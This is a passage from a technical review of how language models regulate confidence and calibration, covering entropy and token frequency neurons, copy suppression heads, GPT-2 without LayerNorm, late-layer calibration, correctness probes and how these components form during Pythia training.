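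An answer that a model has correctly copied from a document can therefore look more uncertain than it should. To correct for this, Kuleshova and colleagues reduce the entropy score when induction heads are active. Across six models with 4 to 13 billion parameters, the adjusted score was competitive with the best existing methods for detecting unsupported answers.

### Falling back on word frequencies

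Another way to lower confidence is to move the output towards the overall frequencies of tokens, which are the best forecast when the context gives no information. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia 410M's output tends to be closer to the token frequencies in the training text when its entropy is higher.

They then found last-layer neurons that shift the output along this line, and called them token frequency neurons. These neurons change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. If f_v is the frequency of token v, adding c × ln f_v to its logit multiplies its probability by f_v^c, before the softmax rescales the total to one. If one token is 10,000 times as common as another, c = 0.1 multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by 10,000^0.1, or about 2.5, and c = −0.1 divides the ratio by the same factor. Unlike entropy neurons, token frequency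 neurons act on the logits directly and can change the ranking of tokens.

In a test similar to the one for entropy neurons, the researchers ablated a neuron, restored the part of the logits that follows the token frequencies, and checked how much of the effect on the loss remained. For the selected neurons, the effect shrank considerably. Similar neurons exist in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, though in GPT-2 Small the entropy neurons had a much larger effect on how close the output was to the token frequencies.

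When one of these neurons, 23.417 in Pythia 410M, is more active, the output's entropy rises and the output moves closer to the token frequencies. The neuron does this by lowering common tokens and raising rare ones, the opposite of what one would expect.

This makes sense if the rest of the network favours common tokens too strongly. Suppose three tokens have frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Lowering the common tokens with c = −0.5 brings the probabilities almost exactly to the frequencies and raises the entropy from 0.75 to 0.91. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model is, on average, biased towards common tokens. The bias is probably in what the other components contribute rather than in the final output, because a trained model that clearly overpredicted common tokens could lower its log loss by shifting a few logits.

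In repeated text, neuron 23.417 raises confidence instead of lowering it. Its activation rises during the second copy, and capping it there raises the entropy. This is probably because the model is often copying a rare token, such as a surname, and lowering the common tokens makes the rare one more likely by comparison.

Later work suggests that the important thing is the direction these neurons write to. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, fitted a single direction in the residual stream whose effect on the logits best matches the logarithms of the token frequencies. It reproduces the frequencies closely in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. The model's output can then be written as

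p(v) ∝ f_v^λ × L(v)

where λ measures how far the final vector extends along this direction, and L(v) comes from everything at right angles to it. On this account, any neuron or attention head changes the model's reliance on token frequencies exactly to the extent that it writes along the direction. Where the context adds little and λ is above 1, the output favours common tokens more than their frequencies justify, and a neuron with the sign of 23.417 would correct it.

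Liu and colleagues measured λ on 200 Wikipedia passages. It started high and fell as the text went on, but stayed high when they shuffled the tokens and jumped back up when they switched to a different article partway through. λ therefore tracks how much information the context provides about the next token, not just the context's length. In Llama-3.1-70B, λ fell below zero, so well into a passage the direction was pushing common tokens down.

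Token frequency neurons and entropy neurons seem to use opposite ends of the unembedding matrix's range of singular values. In Llama-2 13B, Cancedda found that the direction with by far the largest singular value closely tracks token frequency. A step along that direction changes the logits more than an equal step along any other. Entropy neurons write along the directions where such a step changes the logits least.

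### Taking LayerNorm out of GPT-2

If entropy neurons work by making S larger, they should stop working in a model where S never changes. Baroni and colleagues built such models from all four sizes of GPT-2 by replacing S with a constant, its average value. Doing this everywhere at once ruins the model, so they changed one LayerNorm at a time and kept training in between, for 300 to 800 training steps in total. As a control, they trained copies with LayerNorm unchanged for the same number of steps.

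The models without LayerNorm worked almost as well. On OpenWebText, GPT-2 Medium's loss was 2.764 nats without LayerNorm and 2.739 in the control. This gap of 0.025 nats includes every benefit of LayerNorm that further training could not replace, so any such benefit from entropy neurons is probably no larger on this text.

The neurons behaved as predicted. The same three neurons in GPT-2 Medium stood out for their large weights and even effect on the logits in the original model, the control and the model without LayerNorm. In the original, ablating all three lowered the entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. The effect was weaker in the control. Without LayerNorm, ablating them changed neither the entropy nor the loss. Their weights were still large, though a few hundred steps may not be enough for weight decay to shrink them.

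GPT-2 Medium also became more confident without LayerNorm. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its ECE rose to 0.034. The paper gives the original model's ECE as 0.0019, but that is far outside its reported 95% confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020. The correct figure is almost certainly 0.019, which is also close to the 0.022 reported for GPT-2 XL. The calibration error therefore slightly less than doubled, rather than rising eighteenfold as the printed figure would imply.

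Entropy neurons can't account for the whole fall in entropy, which was about 12%, roughly four times as much as when the researchers ablated the three neurons in the original model. Part of the fall may come from the extra training, which by itself lowered the entropy of GPT-2 XL from 2.396 to 2.358. The XL model without LayerNorm had an entropy of 2.381, so it was less confident than the control that had only the extra training, though its ECE was slightly worse (0.025 compared with 0.022). These results are weak evidence that the XL model is significantly overconfident, which is how the paper describes all its models without LayerNorm.

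Ablating the top three neurons in the original XL model also gave a different result from the smaller models. According to the paper, confidence increased "rather than" decreasing. But ablation increased confidence in GPT-2 Medium too, so the sentence probably means that XL's entropy increased, in which case those three neurons were making the largest GPT-2 more confident.

In the most direct check, the researchers ablated the top three entropy neurons in the GPT-2 Small control, which lowered its entropy to about 2.785, the same as in the model without LayerNorm. If these neurons were the only important difference between the two models, their log loss should also have been about the same, but it still differed by about 0.06 nats, or 2%. Two models with the same average entropy can be confident in different places, and only one of them may be confident where it is right.

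Removing LayerNorm also changes many other things in the network. In GPT-2 Medium, the very large vector at the first token disappeared, and the share of heads using that token as an attention sink fell from 55% to 45%. Attention heads and MLP blocks in every layer also received inputs whose size was no longer standardised. Baroni and colleagues suggest that this made them worse at handling uncertainty, which would mean calibration depends on components well before the last layer.

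## Is calibration the work of a few components or of the whole network?

Current evidence suggests both. A few neurons in the last layer seem to do little except adjust confidence, but most of a model's calibration probably comes from elsewhere in the network.

The studies behind the two positions disagree less than their wording suggests. Stolfo and colleagues wrote of "dedicated circuitry" but also expected other components to regulate confidence. Joshi and colleagues called calibration "a distributed phenomenon" but presented their work as a complement to research on the last layer. Stolfo's group changed single neurons and measured the effect on the output, while Joshi's group read the model's predictions after every layer.

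### A late fall in calibration error

Joshi and colleagues mainly used MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The prompt ends with "Answer:", so the next token should be one of the option letters. They applied the logit lens after each layer and calculated accuracy, ECE and maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin.

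In Phi-2, whose layers run from 0 to 31, accuracy stayed near chance (25%) until about layer 22 and leveled off by about layer 26. Calibration error rose until about layer 28 and then fell through the last layer. The model appeared to choose an answer, become too confident in it, and then become less confident without changing the answer. The researchers call this last stage a confidence correction phase. They also found it on MMLU in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B.

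The phase was hard to isolate on four other datasets because accuracy kept improving with depth. If a model's confidence stays at 0.9 while its accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, its calibration error halves.

Phi-2 also has entropy neurons, but these are in layer 31. They may contribute to the last step of the correction, but they can't explain why calibration error was already falling before that layer.

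The pattern also appears when models classify news articles as real or fake. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on this task in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*. On the original articles, confidence rose above accuracy and then fell in the final layers for all nine model-dataset pairs. Llama-3 8B at its final layer had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.016 on one dataset but 0.173 on a harder one.

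Rewriting the fake news articles in the style of reputable newspapers and the real ones in the style of tabloids cut accuracy to 56–69% of its original level. The models remained about as confident as before, so their ECE rose by 0.23 to 0.35. Whatever lowers confidence in the late layers therefore doesn't reliably depend on whether the answer is right. A roughly fixed reduction that suits familiar text would produce similar results.

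### Testing the output matrix and a late-layer vector

Joshi and colleagues tested whether calibration in Phi-2 depends on the directions that entropy neurons write to. They removed the smallest 5%, 10% or 15% of the singular values from the unembedding matrix and measured again. Accuracy barely changed. The ECE fluctuated slightly and the maximum calibration error somewhat more, but the changes in the middle layers included both increases and decreases.

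This test provides little evidence about entropy neurons because it doesn't block their main mechanism. These neurons act by increasing S, the number by which the normalisation divides, and the normalisation comes before the unembedding matrix. Trimming the matrix leaves their effect on S unchanged, so they should work almost as well as before. To block them, researchers would have to hold S fixed or remove those directions from the stream before the normalisation.

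The second experiment looked for a direction that carries the correction. If r_i is the residual stream after layer i, the researchers defined

u_i = (r_i − r_{i−1}) / |r_i − r_{i−1}|

c = (u_29 + u_30 + u_31) / 3

The vector c is the average direction in which the last three layers move the stream. Adding a small multiple of it to Phi-2's residual stream lowered both calibration errors without reducing accuracy. A vector computed from MMLU's humanities questions also worked on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA. It did not lie mainly in the directions that entropy neurons use, which suggests a different mechanism. (An appendix describes finding the direction with linear probes instead, so the exact method is unclear.)

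The same approach gave no consistent improvement in Mistral 7B, Llama-2 7B or Llama-3 8B. All four models showed the correction phase, but only Phi-2 had a usable direction, so the direction can't be the general explanation. Even in Phi-2, the improvement might not be specific to c. Adding any vector at right angles to the stream makes the stream longer and shrinks the logits, which would help an overconfident model. Adding random vectors of the same length would be an important test of whether c matters.

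### Is the correction partly an effect of the logit lens?

The evidence for the correction phase depends on logit-lens readings of layers that training never fitted to the output matrix. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens gives some tokens too much probability until the very end of the network, a range that would include the layers where Phi-2 looks overconfident.

*Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) shows how such a mismatch can look like a late correction. It studies recursive language models, which pass the text through the same layers several times, and measures the temperature that best calibrates their predictions at different depths. In models trained at one fixed depth, this temperature was between 1.38 and 1.63 at every shorter depth, a sign of overconfidence, then dropped to about 1.00 at full depth. In models trained at varying depths, it stayed near 1 throughout. The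 fixed-depth models were overconfident at shorter depths because training had fitted the output step only to full depth.

This probably doesn't fully explain Phi-2, where calibration error fell over several layers rather than all at once at the end. But Phi-2 is a different kind of model, and the two effects could occur together.

Repeating the measurements with the tuned lens would help but wouldn't settle the question, because fitting that lens brings each layer's reading as close as possible to the final output. This would tend to remove overconfidence from the reading itself, so whether a model is "overconfident at layer 28" depends partly on how researchers read that layer.

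Results in other languages are also evidence against a general correction in the late layers. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that calibration on English questions improved steadily with depth, while for many other languages it was best before the final layer and then got worse. Most non-English languages showed this pattern in all eight model families studied. In Llama-3, which has 32 layers, calibration for these languages was best at layer 24 or later. The English result also differs from the rise and fall in calibration error that Joshi and colleagues found in Llama-3 8B, possibly because the studies measured confidence differently.

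### Falling confidence without a suppression component

Even if late layers do lower confidence, they don't need a component that specialises in this, because promoting a competing token also makes the top token less likely. In a toy example where tokens A, B and C have logits of 4, 2 and 0, a late head that adds 1 to B's logit in response to evidence for B lowers A's probability from 0.87 to 0.72 and raises the entropy from 0.44 to 0.64.

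The normalisation can have a similar effect, because any late component that increases the length of the residual stream vector also shrinks what earlier layers contributed to the logits, whatever else it does. A gradual fall in confidence could be the sum of many such side effects.

However, there are many suppressing neurons. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found that they were most common in the final layers of every model it examined, and that entropy sometimes rose in those layers in Pythia models. But suppressing neurons can also make a model more confident. In the toy example, if a suppressing neuron lowers B's logit by 1, A's probability rises from 0.87 to 0.94. Counting these neurons therefore doesn't show how much they reduce confidence overall.

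### Signals that predict correctness

Another line of research looks inside the network for information about whether an answer is right. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, trained a probe, a small separate network, on the internal activations of three models with 7 billion parameters. For each answer option, the probe predicts

r = 1 − p if the option is right, and r = −p if it is wrong

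where p is the model's probability for that option. Training minimises the squared error, so the best prediction is the average value of r. If options like this one are right with frequency q, that average is q − p, the model's overconfidence with the sign reversed. CORAL adds the prediction to p and rescales the results to sum to one.

On MMLU, this cut Mistral 7B's ECE from 18.5% to 3.3% and raised its accuracy from 61% to 64%. The probe also improved results on four datasets it was not trained on.

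To see whether individual features carried this information, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into many features, few of which are active at once. They chose 300 features, partly because they correlated with r, and ablated them one at a time. The ECE changed by an average of only 0.0125 percentage points. Steering with the 128 most useful features together slightly lowered accuracy and slightly raised the ECE. Miao and colleagues conclude that signals of correctness are spread across many neurons.

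But CORAL changes the output probabilities rather than the activations, so its success shows that the information is present without showing that the model uses it. The large gains suggest that the model leaves much of it unused. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, the correction raised DeepSeek 7B's accuracy from 56% to 73%, so much of the improvement must come from better information about the answers rather than from rescaling the model's existing confidence.

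A signal can also be spread over many neurons and still occupy very few directions. Suppose a signal lies along one direction that weights all 4,096 entries of an activation equally. Removing one entry would remove only about 0.02% of the signal, but removing the direction would remove all of it.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such a structure in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Their probes distinguished right answers from wrong ones best with 2 to 8 dimensions, and did worse with more. In GPT-2 Small, the chance that a probe ranked a right answer above a wrong one fell from 76% with 3 dimensions to 62% with 32.

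They also tested whether models use these directions:

- Pushing the residual stream of Qwen2 7B along the probe's direction changed the error rate from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other. Random directions changed it by less than one percentage point.
- Erasing the direction reduced the probe's performance to chance in all five models tested. This shows that the probe needs the direction, but not that the model does.
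- Swapping parts of the activations between right and wrong answers worked best with 1 to 5 dimensions, so Cho and colleagues concluded that the causal effect needs at most five.

These experiments concern correctness, which can differ sharply from the model's confidence in its output. On TruthfulQA, the output entropy of four models identified wrong answers barely better than chance, while the probes ranked right answers above wrong ones 80% to 94% of the time. So a direction that carries information about correctness may not be the one that sets confidence.

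### An internal record that barely affects output entropy

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for a record of confidence in the internal states of Llama-3.1 70B. They grouped the states by the entropy of the model's next-token prediction and averaged each group. The averages formed an orderly curve, so a state's position along it indicated how uncertain the prediction would be.

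The researchers then pushed the model's states towards different points on the curve. If the model used this record to set its confidence, pushing towards a point 0.5 nats higher should raise the output entropy by about 0.5 nats. But across targets spanning 0.93 nats, the output entropy moved by only 0.04 nats in chat conversations and 0.06 nats on web text.

A similar record of surprise had a much larger effect. Surprise is −ln p, where p is the probability the model had given to the token it has just read. Pushing the states towards higher surprise raised the output entropy by roughly the intended amount. The comparison isn't exact, because these pushes covered layers 0 to 39, while those for the entropy record covered layers 4 to 20. Such a mechanism could help calibration, since a model should be less confident in its next prediction when its recent ones have failed.

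The entropy result comes from one model and one method for finding the record. A more influential record might exist elsewhere in the model, or the model might compute its confidence only in later layers.

### What would make a component dedicated?

A component dedicated to confidence must be both influential, meaning that changing it changes the model's confidence, and specialised, meaning that it does little else. A component can be readable, meaning that its activity indicates how confident the model is, without being either.

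| Component or signal | Readable | Influential | Specialised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy neurons (Stolfo and colleagues) | Partly: some become more active in repeated text | Yes | Largely in some models, less so in Pythia and Gemma |
| Head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small | Not the main question | Yes | In copy suppression, which may serve other purposes |
| Late-layer vector (Joshi and colleagues) | Not tested | Yes, in Phi-2 only | Accuracy unchanged, other effects unknown |
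| CORAL's signal (Miao and colleagues) | Yes, for correctness | Not tested | Not tested |
| Low-dimensional signal (Cho and colleagues) | Yes, for correctness | Changes the error rate | Not tested |
| Entropy record (G. and Lindsey) | Yes | Barely | Not tested |
| Surprise record (G. and Lindsey) | For surprise | Yes | Unknown |

Entropy neurons are the strongest candidates for components that specialize in calibration. Ablating them changes the output entropy, as Kuleshova and colleagues also found, and in Llama-2 7B it rarely changed the top-ranked token. They are also easier to test because they are in the last layer, whereas an attention head in the middle of the network can also affect the output through every later layer.

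Even for these neurons, the evidence that they affect confidence is stronger than the evidence that they affect calibration. Stolfo and colleagues mostly measured entropy and loss, and describe entropy as a rough proxy for confidence. A neuron that raises entropy improves calibration only where the model would otherwise be overconfident.

The answer may also depend on the kind of confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found compact circuits that inflate the confidence models state in words, and changing a few of their components substantially improved calibration. This is good evidence of a localised mechanism for stated confidence, but stated confidence is not the same as the probability a model assigns to a token.

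A component can be dedicated to lowering confidence and still account for little of a model's calibration. For example, removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Medium disabled its entropy neurons but raised its expected calibration error (ECE) by only about 1.5 percentage points. Copy suppression heads are weaker in Llama-2, which may mean that larger models spread suppression across more components. A search for single components could then find very little, even if suppression as a whole mattered just as much as in smaller models.

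## Did log loss cause these components to form?

Researchers know that some suppression components lower the log loss of a finished model, but not whether log loss made them form. The clearest evidence about their origin is that copy suppression heads develop later in training than the copying they correct. That order fits an explanation based on the loss, but also ones based on the training text or the architecture.

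The argument that log loss is the cause goes like this:

1. Log loss penalises overconfidence.
2. A model's earlier layers learn to copy tokens too confidently.
3. Adding a corrector in a later layer is easier for gradient descent than repairing the copier.
4. So training produces correctors.

Step 1 is true only of the final probabilities. A weak copier gives the same loss as a strong copier followed by a suppressor, so step 1 can't explain why the model uses two components instead of one. The argument therefore depends on steps 2 and 3.

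### Is a corrector easier to learn than a better copier?

Suppose a copier adds *a* to a token's logit and a later head subtracts *b*. The token comes next 60% of the time, but the model gives it a probability of about 0.9. Either lowering *a* or raising *b* would fix this equally well. The table shows where training would end up in three toy versions of the problem, with all other tokens treated as one outcome.

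| How training changes the strengths | Copier (a) | Suppressor (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 2.20 | 0.01 |
| Gradient descent on a and b directly | 1.31 | 0.90 |
| Gradient descent, each strength a product of two weights | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| The same, but every weight moves at the same speed | 0.84 | 0.44 |

In the first version, the loss pushes a down as hard as it pushes b up, so the two share the correction equally. The second version is closer to a real attention head, whose effect depends both on how much it attends to a token and on how strongly it writes. When both weights are near zero, changing either barely affects the output, so the suppressor learns slowly and nearly all the correction comes from the copier. The third version imitates optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's gradient. The suppressor then changes more than in the second version, but still less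 than the copier.

If a copier is too confident everywhere, gradient descent should mostly weaken it. Step 3 is more plausible when the copier is too confident only in some contexts. Suppose the token comes next 90% of the time in half of the contexts and 30% in the other half, and the copier can't tell them apart. Its best single prediction is 60%. There, the average slope of the loss with respect to the copier's strength is zero, so on average training doesn't strengthen or weaken it. But a later head that could recognise the 30% contexts would lower the loss by suppressing the token there.

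A later head that could recognise the 90% contexts would lower the loss just as quickly by promoting the token. Log loss therefore rewards later layers for telling contexts apart, but does not favour suppression over promotion. Something else must determine which one develops, such as which contexts are easier to recognise. Copy suppression heads have an obvious advantage over the copier because they can read the prediction it has already written.

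### Three theories about negative heads

McDougall and colleagues say in *Copy Suppression* that they don't know why these heads form. In an appendix, they offer three speculative theories, each with some evidence and a possible test.

One theory is that negative heads form to reduce overconfidence, since under log loss a model gains less and less from added confidence as it nears certainty. The evidence is that head L10H7 affects entropy and overconfidence in GPT-2 Small, though the researchers warn that this could be incidental. They propose testing the theory by examining a model just as a negative head is forming, finding the texts where the head lowers the loss most, and checking whether the wrong token had such a high probability that more confidence would have gained almost nothing.

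Another theory is that the heads form to undo naive copying. Most words become more likely to appear again once they have appeared in a text, so heads in earlier layers might learn to copy them indiscriminately. Heads in later layers would then suppress the copies that don't belong, such as the second "love" in "All's fair in love and love". If so, negative heads should form at about the same time as other heads learn to copy. Researchers can check this in versions of a model saved at different stages of training.

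The last theory is that negative heads offset a side effect of using the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to compute logits. In models that do this, a token's vector tends to raise that token's own logit, so the model initially tends to predict the current token again. The strongest negative heads that McDougall and colleagues found were in GPT-2 Small and in GPT-2 models trained at Stanford, all of which use one matrix for both steps. If the theory is right, a negative head should mostly attend to the current token early in training. However, Pythia models use separate matrices and also have copy suppression heads, so this theory can't be the whole explanation.

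These theories are hard to separate by looking at a finished model. For example, L10H7 often fails to suppress function words such as "of" and "the". All three theories can explain this:

- Function words have small vectors in the unembedding matrix, which may make predictions of them less confident.
- Seeing "of" once says little about whether it will appear again, so there is no naive copying to undo.
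- Small vectors also give a token less of a push to repeat itself.

McDougall and colleagues also distinguish why a head forms from the main way it lowers the loss once training is over. For example, L10H7 suppresses variants of a word as well as exact copies, but it may have learned to suppress variants long after it formed. For the same reason, measurements of its effect on calibration in the finished model are limited evidence of why it formed.

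### Copying comes before suppression in Pythia

Dahiya and Blondin tracked copying and suppression through training in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, using the indirect object identification task. A prompt in this task might mention Mary and John and then say that John gave a drink to someone. The model should prefer "Mary", the name that appears once, to "John".

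The models got worse at choosing between the two names before they got better. Accuracy started near 50%, fell to about 32% in the 160M model by step 2,000 of training, and later rose almost to 100%. In the two larger models, it fell to 29% and 36%. The same dip occurred in nine more training runs of the 160M model, which varied the random seed, the order of the data or the initial weights. It also appeared with new names and sentence templates.

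Meanwhile, the 160M model's log loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text fell at every checkpoint tested, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Presumably, the model learned to copy repeated names because doing so helps with enough ordinary text, even though it gives the wrong answer in sentences like this one.

To find the cause, the researchers identified heads whose output made the model's preference worse at the low point, then replaced that output with its average over sentences in which no name repeats. This increased the right name's lead in all three models, by between 0.29 and 0.80. They also replaced only the information that these heads read at the first "John" with information from another name. The heads' support shifted to the new name, which is good evidence that they were copying.

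Next, they took the head that contributes most to suppressing the wrong name at the end of training (L8H9 in the 160M model) and traced it back through training.

| Training step | Log loss on ordinary text | Attention to the second "John" | Output in the direction of "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.73 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (low point) | 3.14 | 0.0088 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 2.96 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
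| 5,000 | 2.80 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 (end) | – | 0.934 | −6.220 |

At the low point, the head paid less than 1% of its attention to the repeated name and barely lowered that name's logit. A thousand steps later, its attention to the name had risen to 85%, and the model was starting to recover. In the 410M model, the head's attention rose similarly, from 6% to 72%, but later settled at 34%.

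The researchers then copied the finished head's weights into the model at its low point and left everything else alone.

| Model | Right name's lead at the low point | With the finished head | At the end of training | Share of improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −0.75 | 0.85 | 3.79 | 35% |
| Pythia 410M | −0.70 | 1.88 | 3.09 | 68% |
| Pythia 1B | −0.54 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 41% |

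Copying the finished weights of one head was enough to make all three models prefer the right name on average. Copying those of eight randomly chosen heads recovered at most 11% of the improvement, and made the 160M model slightly worse. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 raised the 160M model's accuracy only from 32% to 36%, so the head had to learn a different computation, not just strengthen its early output.

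The transplant is also relevant to step 3 of the causal argument. The finished head worked inside the early network, so much of the information it needs was already available before the head had learned to use it. However, the researchers measured its effect on the two names, not on the loss for ordinary text. A suppressor at training step 2,000 might have helped with these sentences but hurt the model elsewhere, in which case log loss would not yet have rewarded it.

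In a separately trained 160M model with more frequent checkpoints, the copying heads were reliably harmful from step 1,800, but the heads that end up suppressing the name became reliably helpful only at step 6,000. The effects became statistically clear at these steps, so the components may have started to form earlier.

These results support the theory that negative heads undo naive copying, at least in the sense that there was copying to undo before they formed. They support the overconfidence theory less. At its low point, the 160M model gave "John" an average probability of only 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%, and its top choice was neither name on 99% of prompts. The copying was indiscriminate, but these probabilities were far below the range where more confidence would stop reducing the loss.

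With these probabilities, if "Mary" comes next, the slope of the log loss is −0.988 for the "Mary" logit and 0.024 for the "John" logit, so the loss pushes "Mary" up about 40 times as hard as it pushes "John" down. Training on sentences like these would therefore do little directly to form a suppressor at this stage. Log loss may reward suppression on other text, where the model copies more confidently, but researchers would need to run McDougall and colleagues' first test on ordinary text to find out.

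### The role is more stable than the head

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found roughly the same timing in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, which followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. Name movers, the heads that copy the right name, emerged after about 2 to 8 billion tokens. Copy suppression heads emerged on the same timescale, though at varying speeds and strengths. Each Pythia training step covers 2.1 million tokens, so the low point that Dahiya and Blondin found in the 160M model comes at about 4 billion tokens, within that range. However, the 2024 study measured each kind of head as a group and doesn't show which kind came first.

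Tigges and colleagues also found that individual heads stop performing a function and other heads start performing it. One head in Pythia 160M started acting as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. The model's overall method for the task stayed the same, and name movers and copy suppression heads together still accounted for more than 70% of its performance.

The suppressing head also varies between training runs. Dahiya and Blondin found that the main suppressor was L10H10 in one Stanford GPT-2 model and L10H7 in another trained with a different random seed. In both models, that head had almost no effect at step 1,500, when copying was already doing harm. If different heads keep ending up in the same role, an accident of one head's initial weights is unlikely to be the cause. Something the runs share must favour suppression, but it could be the kind of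 architecture or the training text rather than the loss.

A head's role in the finished model also may not show what it did earlier in training. In the official Pythia 160M model, the group of heads that harmfully copied the repeated name at the low point eventually became helpful.

### Does the training data set the order?

Developers trained all of these models on log loss, so comparing them can't show what the loss contributes. Dahiya and Blondin say they can't explain why copying develops before suppression. Suppression may be useless until there is something to suppress, or the order may depend on the training text.

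They did test the effect of the data by training small models from scratch. For an eight-layer model, they replaced some of the ordinary training text with "Mary and John" sentences and kept the initial weights the same.

| Share of name sentences | Lowest accuracy during the dip | Final accuracy on new names | Final accuracy on names seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no recovery | 28% | 22% |
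| 5% | 46% | 90% | 100% |
| 15% | 47% | 91% | 100% |
| 30% | no dip found | 76% | 100% |

With the loss unchanged, the amount of relevant data determined whether the model dipped and whether it recovered. Two more training runs at 5% and 15% also dipped and then recovered. There was no dip at 30%, perhaps because the model learned the right rule so early that the checkpoints missed any period of naive copying. These experiments measured only behaviour, so they don't show whether the models that recovered did so by forming suppressing heads.

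An even simpler experiment used sequences of three symbols. In 90% to 98% of the examples, the model had to repeat the last symbol. In the rest, the first and last symbols were the same and the right answer was the middle one. All ten two-layer models temporarily did worse than chance on the rarer examples. A common copying rule with rare exceptions is therefore enough to produce this dip, without anything specific to language.

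The researchers also trained two small models only on ordinary web text. Both came to prefer the repeated name for long stretches of training, and neither developed Pythia's strong preference for the right name, even after 105,000 and 200,000 steps. These models had both harmful copying and log loss, the two conditions in the causal argument, so those conditions aren't always enough to produce a strong correction. The models may have been too small, or the text may have contained too few examples to make a correction worthwhile.

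Results from other tasks are mixed. When Pythia had to recall a fact while a competing fact was in the text, its accuracy fell from 57% to 8% during training and then rose to 92%. A head that suppresses the competing answer at the end of training had almost no effect during the dip. On subject-verb agreement, where the model must ignore a distracting noun, the researchers replaced the model's internal state at that noun. This helped slightly both early and late in training, so the effect never reversed. The test didn't involve a suppressing head, so it is weak evidence about when suppression forms.

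Data also affects copying directly. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that induction heads form later when the tokens they attend to and copy are more varied. In experiments on a model with 14 million parameters, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that changes to the training data made some induction heads stronger or weaker, while others changed little. The heads kept their copying role throughout. If suppression depends on copying, data that delays or strengthens copying could also change when suppressors form.

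### Do costly weights have to be useful?

We have no comparable record of how entropy neurons, the last-layer neurons that flatten the whole distribution, develop in training. The main argument about their origin is based on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that neurons with large weights are therefore more likely to be important. Stolfo and colleagues applied this to entropy neurons, which keep large weights but barely affect the logits directly, and inferred that they must lower the loss in some other way.

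Weight decay multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0006 and λ = 0.1, a weight that the loss never pushed on would halve about every 11,600 steps. For plain gradient descent, the argument can be made exact. Suppose training settles where the loss plus (λ/2)|w|² is at a minimum, with w standing for a neuron's weights. The two slopes must then cancel, so making the neuron 1% larger would lower the loss by

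0.01 × λ|w|²

A neuron with weights three times as long as another's must therefore offer nine times the benefit from the same percentage growth.

Real training is noisier, and weights can stay large without any benefit. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, studied AdamW, a widely used version of Adam with weight decay. AdamW rescales gradients, so even pure noise pushes each weight by roughly η per step. If these pushes are random, the squared length of a vector with C weights changes at each step to approximately

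|w|² × (1 − 2ηλ) + η²C

The length stops changing when it reaches √(ηC / 2λ). For a neuron in GPT-2 Small, which writes a vector of 768 numbers, the settings above would give a length of about 1.5, even if the neuron did nothing useful. Kosson and colleagues found that this simplified model's predictions held well in a variety of real networks.

So surviving weight decay doesn't by itself show that a neuron is useful. Comparing neurons gives stronger evidence, because random pushes should leave all the neurons in a layer with output vectors of about the same length, and those of GPT-2's entropy neurons are unusually long. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), an overview of optimisers, likewise describes weight decay as evening out the balance between gradients and weights across layers and neurons. A neuron with a much longer output vector than its neighbours has probably had a consistent push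 from the loss. This isn't certain, because the formula for the final length assumes that a vector's length doesn't affect the output, and an entropy neuron works through its length.

The weight-decay argument has other limits. It doesn't apply to Llama-3-8B, where Tighidet and colleagues found that the neurons with the properties of entropy neurons had smaller weights than others. It also implies only that a neuron is useful, not what it is useful for. Most of the largest neurons in GPT-2 Medium's last layers respond mainly to the token that marks the beginning of a text, which may have nothing to do with calibration. Finally, the argument concerns why a neuron keeps its weights, and the neuron could have formed for a different reason.

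Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout encourages entropy neurons to form. If they are right, two models trained on the same loss but with different amounts of dropout could have different numbers of these neurons. The researchers leave open what determines whether the neurons emerge.

Weight decay also favors a weaker copier over a stronger copier paired with a suppressor when both have the same effect on the logit. If a strength is the product of two weights, the smallest sum of squared weights that can produce a strength of a is 2a. A single copier of strength 1.5 then needs a sum of at least 3, while a copier of strength 2 and a suppressor of strength 0.5 need at least 5 for the same effect. Weight decay should therefore gradually remove a suppressor that only cancels part of a copier's output. Suppressors like L10H7 that survive a long training run probably do something that a weaker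 copier couldn't, such as suppressing a token only where copying it would be a mistake.

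## What happens to confidence when the training objective changes?

Language models usually become more confident when developers stop scoring their probabilities and start rewarding right answers. Post-training makes this change, and it often leaves models worse calibrated than their base models. Changing the loss is also the most direct way to test whether log loss produces suppression components, but the studies below mostly measured model outputs, and only one examined such components.

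### Training on the Brier and spherical scores

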